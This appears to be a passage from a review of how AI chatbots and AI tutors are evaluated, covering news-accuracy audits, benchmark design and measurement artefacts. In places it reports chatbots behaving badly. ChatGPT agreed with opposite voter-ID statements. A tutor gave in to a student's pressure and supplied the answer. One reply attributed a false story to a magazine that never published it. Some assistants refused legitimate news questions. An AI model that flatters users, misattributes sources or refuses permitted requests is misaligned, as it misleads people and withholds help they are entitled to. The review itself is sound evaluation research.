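The low Hindi scores could have at least three causes. The models may understand Hindi less well, their searches may find worse sources in Hindi, or publishers may block them from the pages they need.

The test without search is the best evidence against the first explanation. Without search, GPT-5's score fell by about 31 points on the US and Canada questions but only about 15 on the Hindi ones, leaving it close to 60% on both. If GPT-5 had trouble understanding Hindi questions, it should have done worse on them without search too, but most of the gap appeared only when it could search. The result doesn't show how well GPT-5 reads Hindi articles, and the Hindi answer options may have been easier to guess.

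Access varies a lot between chatbots. The BBC uses a robots.txt file to tell automated programs which pages they may visit, and it has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its articles without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its replies, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9% and Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1%. GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited it. The Gemini figures may be too low because many Gemini citations are redirect links that hide the source.

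The three chatbots that cited the BBC were also the three most accurate, so access to the BBC may have helped them. It isn't essential, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without citing the BBC once. Access also explains little of the Hindi gap. Grok 4 cited the BBC about a quarter as often in Hindi as in the other languages, and its accuracy was 10.9 points lower in Hindi than its average in the others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which never cited the BBC, had a similar drop of 10.1 points. Other Indian publishers may block chatbots too, but the audit did not test this.

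Search is the remaining possible explanation for the weaker Hindi results. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site when answering Hindi questions. This is limited evidence, because English Wikipedia accounted for only 3.1% of those citations and the leading Hindi site, Aaj Tak, for 2.2%, with most of the rest spread across many other sites. The chatbots also used English sources when answering Russian questions. English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together had 5.4% of the citations there, yet average accuracy was 89.9%. English sources may do more harm in Hindi because the questions more often concern local events that the English-language press barely covers.

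Two features of the audit probably widen the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news than the other services, and chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. Hindi accuracy was still lower when the researchers compared only education questions. All the queries also came from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so a person in India might get more Hindi pages. Any part of the gap caused by the servers' location would be a measurement artefact.

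A preference for English may also come from the model. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six open models documents in different languages and held their relevance constant. When the question was in English, the models tended to cite English documents, sometimes even when another document was more relevant. This finding is about English questions, so it doesn't directly explain the Hindi results. But it shows that a better search engine might not be enough, because the model still selects which results to use.

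### Giving the model the right page

One model error published in the audit shows how hard it is to separate search from reasoning. The question was about the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*, which the BBC article put at less than C$5 million, or US$3.6 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two sources with the C$5 million figure and a third that gave "$3.6 million". It misread the third figure as Canadian dollars and chose "C$3.6m". Suzgun and colleagues present this as a failure of "retrieval and grounding", although the search had found the right information.

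To separate the two, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, put each wrong answer through a series of tests:

1. They check whether the search returned the pages needed, or others with the same information. If it did not, a model judge decides whether the queries were at fault.
2. They give the model only the right pages. If it still fails, it has trouble interpreting them.
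3. If it succeeds, they give it the right pages together with the other pages it had found. If it now fails, the other pages misled it.

The third problem was the most common for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both often had the right evidence but were misled by pages that were outdated or about something slightly different. Human checks agreed closely with the method's verdicts (kappa = 0.93).

This conflicts with the audit's conclusion less than it seems to. The audit's questions mostly ask for one detail from one article, so the main difficulty is finding a page with that detail. Hu and colleagues used questions that require several steps, and many came from a collection whose writers had revised each question until leading models failed it. Judging from the scores, there were 144 questions, of which GPT-5.4 got 43 wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 51 wrong. The two studies also classify errors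 differently. If a search returns both the right article and a misleading one, and the model uses the misleading one, the audit's judges would probably count this as a search failure and Hu and colleagues would count it as a model failure.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) shows that a model can also waste a good search by not opening the results. On August 8, 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Across all the tests with its normal search tool, Luna answered from the search results without opening a page 53.6% of the time.

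Luna did this only 9.9% of the time when the researchers gave it a fixed list of ten results and different tools for opening them, so the behaviour depends on the product as well as the model. It did not make Luna less accurate overall, since Luna scored 93.5% on plain questions with its normal search and 91.8% with the fixed list.

The researchers asked three open models to check outdated claims about which club an athlete plays for. The prompt first included a list of search results containing the right page, and then the page itself.

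| Model | Accepted the old claim with search results | Accepted the old claim with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

The first two models could read the page correctly, so their errors came from how they used the search results. Qwen3-8B, the smallest, still accepted the old claim in 8 of 49 cases when given the correct page, which looks like a real capability gap.

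The same kind of comparison could settle the cause of the Hindi gap. Researchers would give each chatbot the same questions under five conditions, each closer to ordinary use than the one before:

| What the chatbot receives | What a drop from the previous row would indicate |
|---|---|
| An English translation of the article | |
| The Hindi article | Trouble reading Hindi |
| The Hindi article among nine other search results | Trouble choosing between sources |
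| Its own search, from a server in India | Poor queries, a weak search engine or blocked pages |
| Its own search, from a server in the United States | An effect of location |

Repeating the fourth condition with articles from a publisher that admits all the chatbots would then help to separate blocked pages from poor searching.

Such a test would also need newer models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two months before the audit began. The audit's scores describe products from early 2026, and changes to a search tool can make those scores out of date even if the model stays the same.

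### Questions with a false premise

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To see how chatbots respond, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions from the US and Canada service, added a sixth option such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer", and gave the questions to four chatbots. They separately checked whether each reply pointed out the false premise.

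| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct with a false premise | Pointed out the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Chatbots often pointed out a question's false premise but failed to choose the intended answer, or did the reverse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the false premise in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so it got at least 32 questions wrong despite pointing out the error. Grok 4 answered at least 11 questions correctly without pointing out the false premise. The researchers suggest that its search often found the true facts anyway.

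The scoring may account for some of this split. One question was what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A helpful reply would give that figure and correct the source, but a chatbot that did so and chose "53%" would be marked wrong, because the intended response was to reject the premise.

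GPT-5's low score is harder to dismiss as a measurement artefact. It pointed out only 36 of the 100 false premises. One altered question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, when the person who had died was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention that he was alive. Its published replies are often very short, so it may have detected some false premises without mentioning them, but a user would be misled either way.

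The fall from 88% to 19% still exaggerates the effect of the false premises, because the two sets of questions also differ in format. The ordinary questions always had a correct answer among five specific options. For the false-premise questions, the intended answer was often a sixth option, "none of the above", and a model that tends not to choose that option would score badly even if it handled false premises well. Adding the same option to the ordinary questions, and making it the right answer to some of them, would show how much of the fall comes from that tendency.

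## Journalists' audits of AI assistants

Each question in the BBC-based audit tested one detail. An ordinary chatbot reply can run to several paragraphs, and it may get that detail right but still mislead, for instance by citing a page that doesn't support it. Journalists have therefore begun to grade whole replies. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such studies with the BBC. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of replies. Fewer than half of those replies had a serious problem with accuracy, so the 45% is not an error rate, although several headlines presented it as one.

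### How the broadcasters graded replies

From May 24 to June 10, 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their content lifted the blocks for the test. Some also added questions about local stories, which brought the total to 3,062 graded replies. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below cover the 2,709 replies to the shared questions.

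The graders were 271 journalists at the participating broadcasters, who did not see the assistants' names. They judged each reply on five criteria:

- Are the facts and any direct quotes accurate?
- Do the cited sources support the claims?
- Does the reply separate opinion from fact?
- Does it add a slant of its own and attribute it to the broadcaster?
- Does it give a non-expert enough context?

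The journalists rated each reply on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of replies, and at least one issue of any severity appeared in 81%.

Some of the problems were plain errors. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same reply, that he had died on April 21. Others counted as problems because of journalistic standards. Gemini wrote for the German broadcaster ARD that it was "crucial" to limit the rise in global temperatures, and attributed this to ARD's news service. The objection was that this made ARD appear to take a side, whether or not the statement was true.

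### A combined measure driven by sourcing

The EBU published its counts for each assistant, so readers can break down the combined figure by assistant. The table gives the share of replies with a significant issue. The row for quotes covers only replies that contained a quote, and the row for added slant covers only replies that drew on the broadcaster's content.

| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
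|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Direct quotes | 11% | 4% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Added slant | 4% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| At least one of these | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% | 45% |

Graders found a significant accuracy issue, in either facts or quotes, in 20% of replies, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%. They flagged another 25% of replies only for other problems, most often sourcing, which brought the combined figure to 45%. Gemini's combined rate was about twice that of the others, but it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the combined figure would have been about 34%.

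A measure of this kind always falls within certain limits. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of all replies that fail each criterion, then

largest of the p's ≤ share with at least one issue ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅.

Here the limits are 31% and 76%. The result of 45% is nearer the lower limit because the same replies often failed on several criteria. Adding a sixth criterion could raise the figure but never lower it, so the combined scores of two audits with different criteria aren't comparable.

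The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gave the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* gave the same figure for how often chatbots are wrong, and a trade site ran the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. A correct answer with no link to a source would have counted towards the 45%, even though it contains no error and misrepresents no reporting.

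The graders found no link to a specific page in 42% of Gemini's replies, and the scoring rule treated this as a significant sourcing issue whatever the reply contained. In 54% of replies, Gemini attributed a claim to a source, with wording such as "according to Radio France", but gave no link or linked to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of replies.

The EBU suggests that its prompt may have caused these attributions. Gemini may have responded to "Use Radio France sources where possible" by mentioning Radio France without finding anything it had published. If so, part of Gemini's 72% is a measurement artefact, because few people phrase their questions that way. Asking the same questions without the opening instruction would show how large that part is. A reply without links is still a fault in a product that people use for news, since they can't check it, but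 it is weak evidence about whether the underlying model can answer the question.

The share of replies with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster graded about 120 replies, so if the true rate of significant accuracy issues were 20% everywhere, chance alone would put most broadcasters between 13% and 27%. Language and access to local sources may explain some of the remaining spread, and differences in how strictly journalists graded probably explain some too. The EBU trained the graders and had project teams check every significant issue, but it does not report how often graders agreed, so it is hard to know how many of the less clear-cut issues a second journalist would have confirmed.

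### Improvement since the first BBC study

The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024. In the BBC's own samples from the two rounds, the share of replies with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). This 14-point drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, and that change could be due to chance.

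The two rounds are not fully comparable. The first used paid or business versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made improvement harder to find. On the other hand, the organisers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer questions were about stories that were still changing. The products have also changed since. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

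The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the first BBC round. In one case, Copilot refused a question about a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients, which was among the country's biggest news stories. The EBU left refusals out of the graded replies, so they did not count as failures in the 45%, but its companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. The main study also criticises assistants for answering when they should admit that nobody knows.

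### When fewer refusals look like more errors

How an audit scores refusals can change the direction of a trend. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots every month on false claims in circulation. It reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). Over the same year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer.

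| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of all answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots spread more falsehoods and also corrected more. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong would show failures falling from 49% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of answers that spread falsehoods rose from 26% to 35%, which is much less than a doubling. Even this rise may not mean that the chatbots got worse at any given question, because the questions they had declined a year earlier were probably harder than average.

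### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot's failure rate also needs to be compared with a search engine's, since people who don't ask a chatbot will often search the web instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison with NewsGuard's help. In July 2026, the researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, like "did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

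NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR checked whether each reply began by answering correctly or challenging the premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that passed all three checks counted as a debunk, one that passed none as a complete failure, and any other as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

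NPR counted only complete failures when comparing chatbots with search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Both rules are lenient, since one sound link on the page or a late caveat in a chatbot's reply could be enough to avoid a failure. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, though Google's debunked most of the stories and Bing's failed on most. Chatbots and search engines listed state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates.

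Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed replies included useful context and links. Some replies in the muddled category do. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Most readers would probably come away believing the story, so it seems reasonable not to count this reply as a debunk.

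A more serious limit is that every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied everything it was asked about would have had a perfect score. The test measures how often chatbots reject false stories (recall), but not how often they wrongly reject true ones (false alarms). Adding questions about surprising but true events would show whether chatbots can tell true stories from false ones. The test also used only 15 stories, all in English, and a few unusually easy ones could have shifted the average noticeably.

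### Questions whose answers change

The choice of questions can affect an audit's failure rate more than the choice of chatbot. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's graders found a significant issue in 48% of replies about whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The same assistants answered all three questions. An auditor could therefore report a higher failure rate by asking about developing stories than by asking about settled facts.

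Breaking news is especially hard for AI assistants. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some of the chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers, even though such chatbots can search the web.

Most auditors ask each question once, so they can't distinguish a persistent error from an occasional one. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

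The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. They were weaker on time-sensitive facts, sometimes giving an old figure or policy as current. They also tended to give one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An answer that is right for England is then wrong for a reader in Scotland. When a question does not indicate where the reader lives, a person might ask or list the differences, so failing to do either is a weakness even though the model may know all four sets of rules.

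An earlier trial by Full Fact gives a much worse impression of the models. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In several cases, models mistook AI-generated pictures for real ones, including one of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The task was also harder because Full Fact's own debunking was not yet online, and some models gave correct answers once it was.

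OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Some of these errors may come from the set-up, because a model that can't open a link can't examine the picture. Google said that Full Fact had tested outdated models, and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when Google tried them. The objection about outdated models applies to two of the three Gemini models tested, but not to the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's retest is also weaker evidence because it took place after Full Fact had published its fact checks.

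### Rankings that reverse

*Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026 by the AI evaluation company Forum AI, tested four chatbots on 3,136 prompts. The prompts ranged from fast-moving subjects, such as the 2026 midterm elections and the stock market, to settled ones, such as the United States' form of government. Forum AI graded the 12,542 replies with AI models it had tuned to agree with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the replies contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

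ChatGPT had the highest rate of significant factual errors in the EBU study but the lowest error rate here, well below Gemini's. The judges' mistakes alone are unlikely to explain its lead over the other chatbots. If they were wrong about 14% of each chatbot's replies, ChatGPT's true rate could be as high as 23%, which is still below the lowest possible rate for Claude, 27%. Gemini's position is less certain because its rate could be anywhere from 11% to 39%. The two studies were also about a year apart and used different model versions, prompts and languages, any of which could have changed the order.

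The threshold for an error also matters. Forum AI counted any verifiable mistake, including a share price that was off by a few dollars. The EBU's main figures include only errors that could materially mislead. Adding minor inaccuracies to the EBU's counts of factual errors raises ChatGPT's rate from 20% to 51% and Gemini's from 14% to 50%. The clear difference between the two assistants almost disappears, even though the graders and replies are the same.

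Forum AI also reports a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms is flawed, meaning that it contains a factual error, leans towards a party or cites a poor source such as foreign state media. Bloomberg Government reported that nearly 36% of answers had a factual error, so about 54% must have failed only on bias or sources. Some of those failures are serious, but one citation of a Chinese state newspaper would be enough to flag an otherwise correct description of the American system of government.

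Leading wording affected the bias results too. Forum AI gave the chatbots two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it received, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it. An audit that used only one of the statements could have mistaken ChatGPT's agreement with the prompt for a fixed political leaning.

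### Whether publishers are fit judges

The broadcasters in the EBU study have an interest in its result. They compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how the assistants use their work. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participating organisations, is one of several Canadian publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. When the EBU announced the results, it also called on regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. One of the five grading criteria is whether a reply wrongly attributes opinions to the broadcasters, which would harm them.

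The broadcasters' own journalists are still well suited to grading these replies. They can find the original report, compare a quote word for word and notice when a reply presents an interviewee's opinion as the broadcaster's. The EBU says checking a single reply could take several hours, and few outsiders would spend that long. The broadcasters did not choose questions to trip the assistants up, and they did not mark a reply down for using other publishers.

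The journalists' interest in the results matters more for some findings than for others. Anyone can check whether Francis was alive in May 2025, whether a quote appears in an article or whether a reply contains a link. Deciding that a reply lacks context takes more judgement. Treating every reply without a link as having a significant issue is also open to question, because links send readers to publishers as well as helping them check the answer. This rule contributed heavily to the 45%.

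Other auditors have interests of their own. NewsGuard sells data that developers use to train and restrict their models, and Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the company's product as infrastructure to help AI companies build better products. Publishers don't always judge AI assistants harshly. NPR, which took part in the EBU study, found a year later that chatbots handled propaganda better than search engines did.

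To measure chatbots' effect on people's beliefs directly, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had people research political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Belief in true information rose and belief in false information fell, to the same extent in both groups. The study covered one country, one election and short sessions, and it did not grade the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't contradict the EBU's error counts. But it does suggest that a reply with faults a journalist would mark as significant can still leave its reader better informed.

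The EBU could have outside experts regrade some replies to find out how much the graders' position affects the results. The experts could also grade short news summaries written by people, without knowing which texts came from an assistant. None of these audits includes a comparison with human writing, so they can't show how many significant issues graders would find in ordinary journalism if they applied the same criteria.

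## AI tutors: replies to student mistakes and results with students

Some researchers grade AI tutors' replies to student mistakes, and others test the students afterwards. Journalists' audits of chatbots seldom include that second kind of test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach* (2026), a review of the research on tutors, adds a step between the reply and the test, which is what the student does with the reply. A good result at one step doesn't guarantee one at the next, because even a clear hint does little for a student who ignores it.

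### Four questions about one mistake

Suppose a tutor asks what 5 times 6 is and the student answers 50. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, use this exchange to explain how they grade the tutor's next reply. They ask four questions:

- Does the reply make clear that the student has made a mistake?
- Does it show where the mistake is and what went wrong?
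- Does it guide the student, for example with a hint or a question, without giving the answer away?
- Does it make clear what the student should do next?

Annotators answer each question with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The fourth reply in the table paraphrases an example from Kochmar and colleagues, who mark it "yes" on the first question. The other replies and verdicts are made up.

| Tutor's reply | Identifies | Locates | Guides | Next step |
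|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well done!" | No | No | No | No |
| "That isn't right." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "That isn't right. 5 × 6 is 30." | Yes | To some extent | No | No |
| "Not quite. 50 is 5 × 10. Could you try 5 × 6 again?" | Yes | Yes | To some extent | Yes |
| "Not quite. 50 is 5 × 10. What is 5 × 5, and what do you get if you add another 5?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third reply is accurate, but it leaves the student with nothing to work out. A student checking finished homework might still prefer it. The criteria best suit a student who is practising and has time to try again.

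Kochmar and colleagues took the four questions from MRBench, a 2025 benchmark of 192 maths conversations. MRBench also grades whether a reply reveals the answer, fits the conversation, has a suitable tone and sounds human.

### Scores for graders, not tutors

Grading replies by hand is slow, so Kochmar and colleagues organised the BEA 2025 shared task, a competition to automate it. People first graded replies from seven language models and from human tutors. More than 50 teams built programs to predict those grades, and the organisers tested the programs on 1,547 replies. The best F1 scores ranged from 58.3 out of 100 for predicting grades on guidance to 71.8 for predicting grades on identifying the mistake.

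These scores measure how well the programs graded the tutors' replies, not how well the tutors taught, so a program could score 100 by correctly grading every reply from a bad tutor.

The competition used macro F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for "yes", "to some extent" and "no", so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. On the first question, the correct verdict was "yes" for 73.6% of the replies. A program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 1 for that verdict, giving an F1 of 0.85. Its F1 for the other two verdicts would be 0, so its macro F1 would be 0.28.

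The graders had most trouble with the middle verdict, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best F1 on the first question rose from 71.8 to 91.9. Ambiguous labels may explain some of that trouble, since the six organisers also sometimes disagreed when grading the same replies (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64).

The published results also contain some information about the tutors. The scores of a program that always picks the most common verdict reveal how often each verdict occurred:

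| Question | Replies marked "yes" | "To some extent" | "No" | Best grader's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 73.6% | 8.9% | 17.5% | 71.8 |
| Locates the mistake | 58.1% | 7.8% | 34.1% | 59.8 |

About a third of the replies did not show the student where the mistake was. This figure combines replies from human tutors and from 2023 and 2024 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so it is weak evidence about current models.

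In a separate part of the competition, programs had to identify which of nine tutors had written a reply, and the best program reached an F1 of 97.0. Each tutor evidently has a distinctive style. An automatic grader might learn to reward a style that good tutors happen to share, and would then underrate a new tutor that teaches equally well in a different style.

### TutorBench and its difficult conversations

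*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested more capable models on 1,490 conversations in six high-school science, maths and computing subjects. The model has to explain something again to a confused student, assess a student's solution, or give a hint. More than half the conversations include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work.

Subject experts wrote an ideal reply for each conversation and turned it into a checklist of 3 to 39 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the tested model's reply by marking which criteria apply to it. Critical criteria add 5 points, minor ones add 1, and some kinds of bad behaviour subtract 5.

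score = points earned, minus penalties / points available

Suppose a checklist has two critical criteria worth 5 points each, three minor ones worth 1 point each, and a 5-point penalty for revealing the answer. A reply that meets both critical criteria and one minor one earns 11 of the 13 points, or 85%. If it also reveals the answer, its score drops to 6 points, or 46%.

The best models in the original study were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, with 55.7% and 55.3%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page adds models released up to spring 2026:

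| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro, by more than the margins of error. Google's models probably didn't become worse at explaining school science over that time. The newer model may write shorter replies that cover fewer of the experts' points. Muse Spark's lead of 12 points could mean that it teaches better or that its replies happen to match such checklists more closely, and we can't tell which from the leaderboard alone.

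The scores are also lower because the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of five models scored below 50%. Scale Labs concludes that the best model in the original study, which scored 55.7%, "fails nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria". That is too strong, because the score includes minor criteria, and a score on conversations selected for difficulty doesn't show that the model would fail nearly half the time with ordinary students.

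The clearest measurement artefact is in the score of ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers. Study mode scored 46.9% on TutorBench, about 8 points below plain GPT-5. It often explains one step and then asks the student a question before going on, but TutorBench grades only the first reply, so everything study mode would have explained later counts as missing. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't suit such replies and left study mode out of the main ranking. But some of the shortfall was real. In one example, study mode told a student that a faulty solution was sound.

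Some of the criteria are also debatable. On average, models met 53.7% of the criteria about recognising a student's correct steps, but only 32.8% of those about including examples or analogies. A student may not need an analogy, so leaving one out is less clearly a fault than missing an error, which is a fault in almost any lesson.

An average score can also hide differences in how a model treats different students. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor the same simulated student on the same questions, changing only what the models were told about the student's background. Tutoring quality varied with that description, most of all when it mentioned immigration or the student's first language. The smallest model was the most consistent, though a model can also be consistent if it teaches all students poorly.

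### Giving the answer away

Chat models tend to answer the question they receive. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, attribute this to training that rewards general helpfulness, which in most settings means solving the user's problem quickly. If they are right, a model that gives the answer away may be able to give a hint instead, and an instruction should be enough to make it do so.

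*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) provides good evidence that it can. The researchers instructed Gemini 3.5 Flash to withhold the answer and guide people with questions. One problem involved a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a whole side. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked what the gate would change. When the participant removed a whole side again, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it. The participant then wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

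Participants made 206 errors in these sessions and reached the right equation during the conversation after 131 of them (64%). No human edited the tutor's messages. The 64% doesn't measure how often a hint gave too much away, but a model that could only recite answers would not have held conversations like this one.

Petukhova and colleagues had models reply to written maths solutions, some right and some wrong, and checked the replies for factual errors, such as a wrong number or a reference to something the student had not written.

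| Model | Replies without factual errors | Same, when the student's solution was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38.1% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 2.1% |

GPT-5 judged all the replies, including its own, so its score may be somewhat too high, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. The small models have a real capability gap here, and an instruction to withhold answers would not close it. Extra training raised another small model, Qwen3-4B, from 11.7% to 43.1%, and to 56.1% when the researchers also told the model whether the student's solution was correct. The second gain suggests that part of the difficulty was noticing the mistake.

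An AI tutor that withholds answers can avoid harming students' learning without improving it. Asher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and others, in which high-school students practised maths with GPT-4. Students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than those who practised with a textbook and notes. Students whose chatbot gave hints avoided this disadvantage but learned no more than the textbook group.

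### Students who don't play along

In teaching, scaffolding means help given in small steps, such as hints and questions, that leaves the work to the student. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, June 2026) reported that tutoring benchmarks assume students will try to answer the tutor's guiding questions, but real students often ignore them and ask for something else.

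The researchers compared nine collections of tutoring conversations. GPT-5-mini rated each turn for the tutor's scaffolding, from 1 to 5, and for the student's uptake, from −1 (the student sets the agenda) to +1 (the student follows the tutor's lead). Each range in the table covers the averages of the collections in that group.

| Conversations | Collections | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
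| Tutoring benchmarks | 4 | 3.02 to 3.97 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Chatbots in real use, told to scaffold | 3 | 2.43 to 4.05 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Chatbots in real use, not told to scaffold | 2 | 1.41 to 1.67 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The highest figures in the second row come from a Khan Academy collection that its publishers filtered to show effective use. Without that collection, uptake in the row was only 0.30 to 0.36. In the chatbots that real students used, more scaffolding correlated weakly with more uptake (0.31 to 0.35).

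In one conversation on a university study platform, the chatbot gave hints until the student demanded the answer, then supplied it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach* treats giving in to pressure as a separate problem from revealing an answer unprompted. A benchmark whose students never push back will not detect tutors that give in to pressure.

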